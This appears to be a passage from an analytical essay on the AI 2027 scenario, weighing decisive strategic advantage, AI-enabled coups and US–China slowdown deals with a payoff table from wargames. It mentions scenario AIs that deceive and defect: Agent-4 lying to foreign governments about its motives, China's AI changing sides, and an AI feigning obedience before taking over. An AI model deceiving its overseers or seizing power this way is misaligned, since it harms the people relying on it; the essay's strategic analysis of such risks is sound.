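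Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to the early American nuclear monopoly. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had a bomb. The United States did not attack, but Alexander considers the logic sound. He thinks whoever gets superintelligence first will have a strong incentive to use it, perhaps for a bloodless change of regime. Restraint was easier to choose in 1947 because the alternative was mass killing, while a bloodless coup would trouble a decent leader much less. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and a leader who shows the same restraint with AI also leaves rivals a chance to catch up.

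Buterin argues that a leader's advantage need not become decisive. In AI 2027, the strongest AI gains enormous destructive power while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for most diseases by 2029. He expects other people to protect themselves with slightly weaker AIs. With them, programmers could find flaws in their software before releasing it, and personal AIs could warn their owners of manipulation.

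His most detailed example is biological attack. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and that stronger immune systems could cut it by another 1.5 times. With the combined 18-fold reduction, a carrier who would otherwise infect 15 people would infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. These rough estimates assume that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone adopts them. But the defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI already in a comfortable position may not risk an attack that could partly fail.

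Such defences would not have saved the Chinese government, which fell because its own AI changed sides. Buterin partly allows for this, since one of his conditions is that local authorities run physical security and are not all controlled by the strongest AI. In AI 2027, China has the second-strongest AI and relies on it for much of its security. Spreading AI more widely protects people only if the AIs they rely on are loyal to them.

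Even a leader with good intentions has trouble proving them. In the AI Futures Project's competing-AIs scenario, the misaligned Agent-4 tells foreign governments that the United States wants to turn them into permanent client states. The United States offers other countries 15% of its AI compute and lets them inspect its data centres if they accept inspections in return. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse because they would still depend on the United States, and they start using Agent-4. Iran later attacks a data centre in the United Arab Emirates owned by the leading American company. Agent-4 lies about its own motives, but its warning about American dominance is accurate, and a larger American lead would make the warning more persuasive.

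A benign leader also needs an AI that shares its goals and members who stay benign once nobody can remove them. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of both would be 64%. Forethought points out that people could also stage a coup with an AI that only pretends to obey them, in which case they might rule briefly before the AI took over. The argument for a benign leader is a good case for a lead large enough to leave time for safety work, but a poor one for a lead large enough to rule the world, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

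### Leverage to begin an agreement, dominance to keep it

The most promising reply to the charge is that using an advantage to obtain a deal differs from using it to impose a result. The difference is real if the weaker side can refuse the deal and can still protect its share after signing. China could do neither in July 2028. Refusing would have left China with a disloyal AI and a much stronger opponent, and signing committed it to replacing its chips with ones that would also enforce a secret bargain against it.

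An agreement led by the stronger state could pass this test. For example, suppose that winning the race is worth 90, losing is worth 10 and an AI takeover is worth nothing, which are invented numbers from Kwa's wargames. Suppose also that both governments put the risk of takeover at 20%, and that an agreement removes it.

| | Value of racing | Value of an equal deal | Value of a 75–25 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
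| The United States, sure to win | 72 | 50 | 75 |
| China, sure to lose | 8 | 50 | 25 |
| Either side, if they are level | 40 | 50 | 75 or 25 |

When the two sides are level, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 40 (80% of 50) to each and an equal deal is better for both. An agreement can therefore be worthwhile even if the United States has no advantage. When the United States is ahead, it can block a deal that China wants, as it did in the "Optimal China" game, or start one itself. It can also offer to restrain itself, which is valuable to China. A slowdown may need this leverage to begin.

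Whether either deal lasts depends on whether the United States keeps its advantage. An equal deal is fragile while the United States is sure of winning, because quitting would raise its payoff by 22, and a new president might decide to do so. Once the two sides are level, neither gains by leaving. A deal that gives the United States 75 and China 25 suits both sides while the United States is dominant, but if China catches up, it would get 40 from racing and only 25 from the deal.

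The good outcome in AI 2027's slowdown ending does depend on one side's decisive advantage, since that side's power grows until it can replace the other's government. This isn't true of every slowdown that a strong state begins. Under Plan A, the United States would use its lead to open negotiations, then give up much of it by publishing its research and giving China the ability to disable new American chips. This would only partly remove the dependence on an advantage, because the United States would keep its lead in computing power, and China's safety would depend on being able to disable enough of those chips in a crisis. MIRI's draft lets a coalition overpower a country that builds dangerous AI. The coalition would still be dominant, but many states would share its power, which makes it harder for one of them to use it for conquest.

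Buterin favours a treaty regulating the most advanced hardware, but he expects military-linked organisations, which he considers the main source of risk, to push hard for exemptions. If they succeeded, two governments could keep all their civilian data centres at the same level while one built a decisive advantage in a military laboratory that inspectors could not enter.
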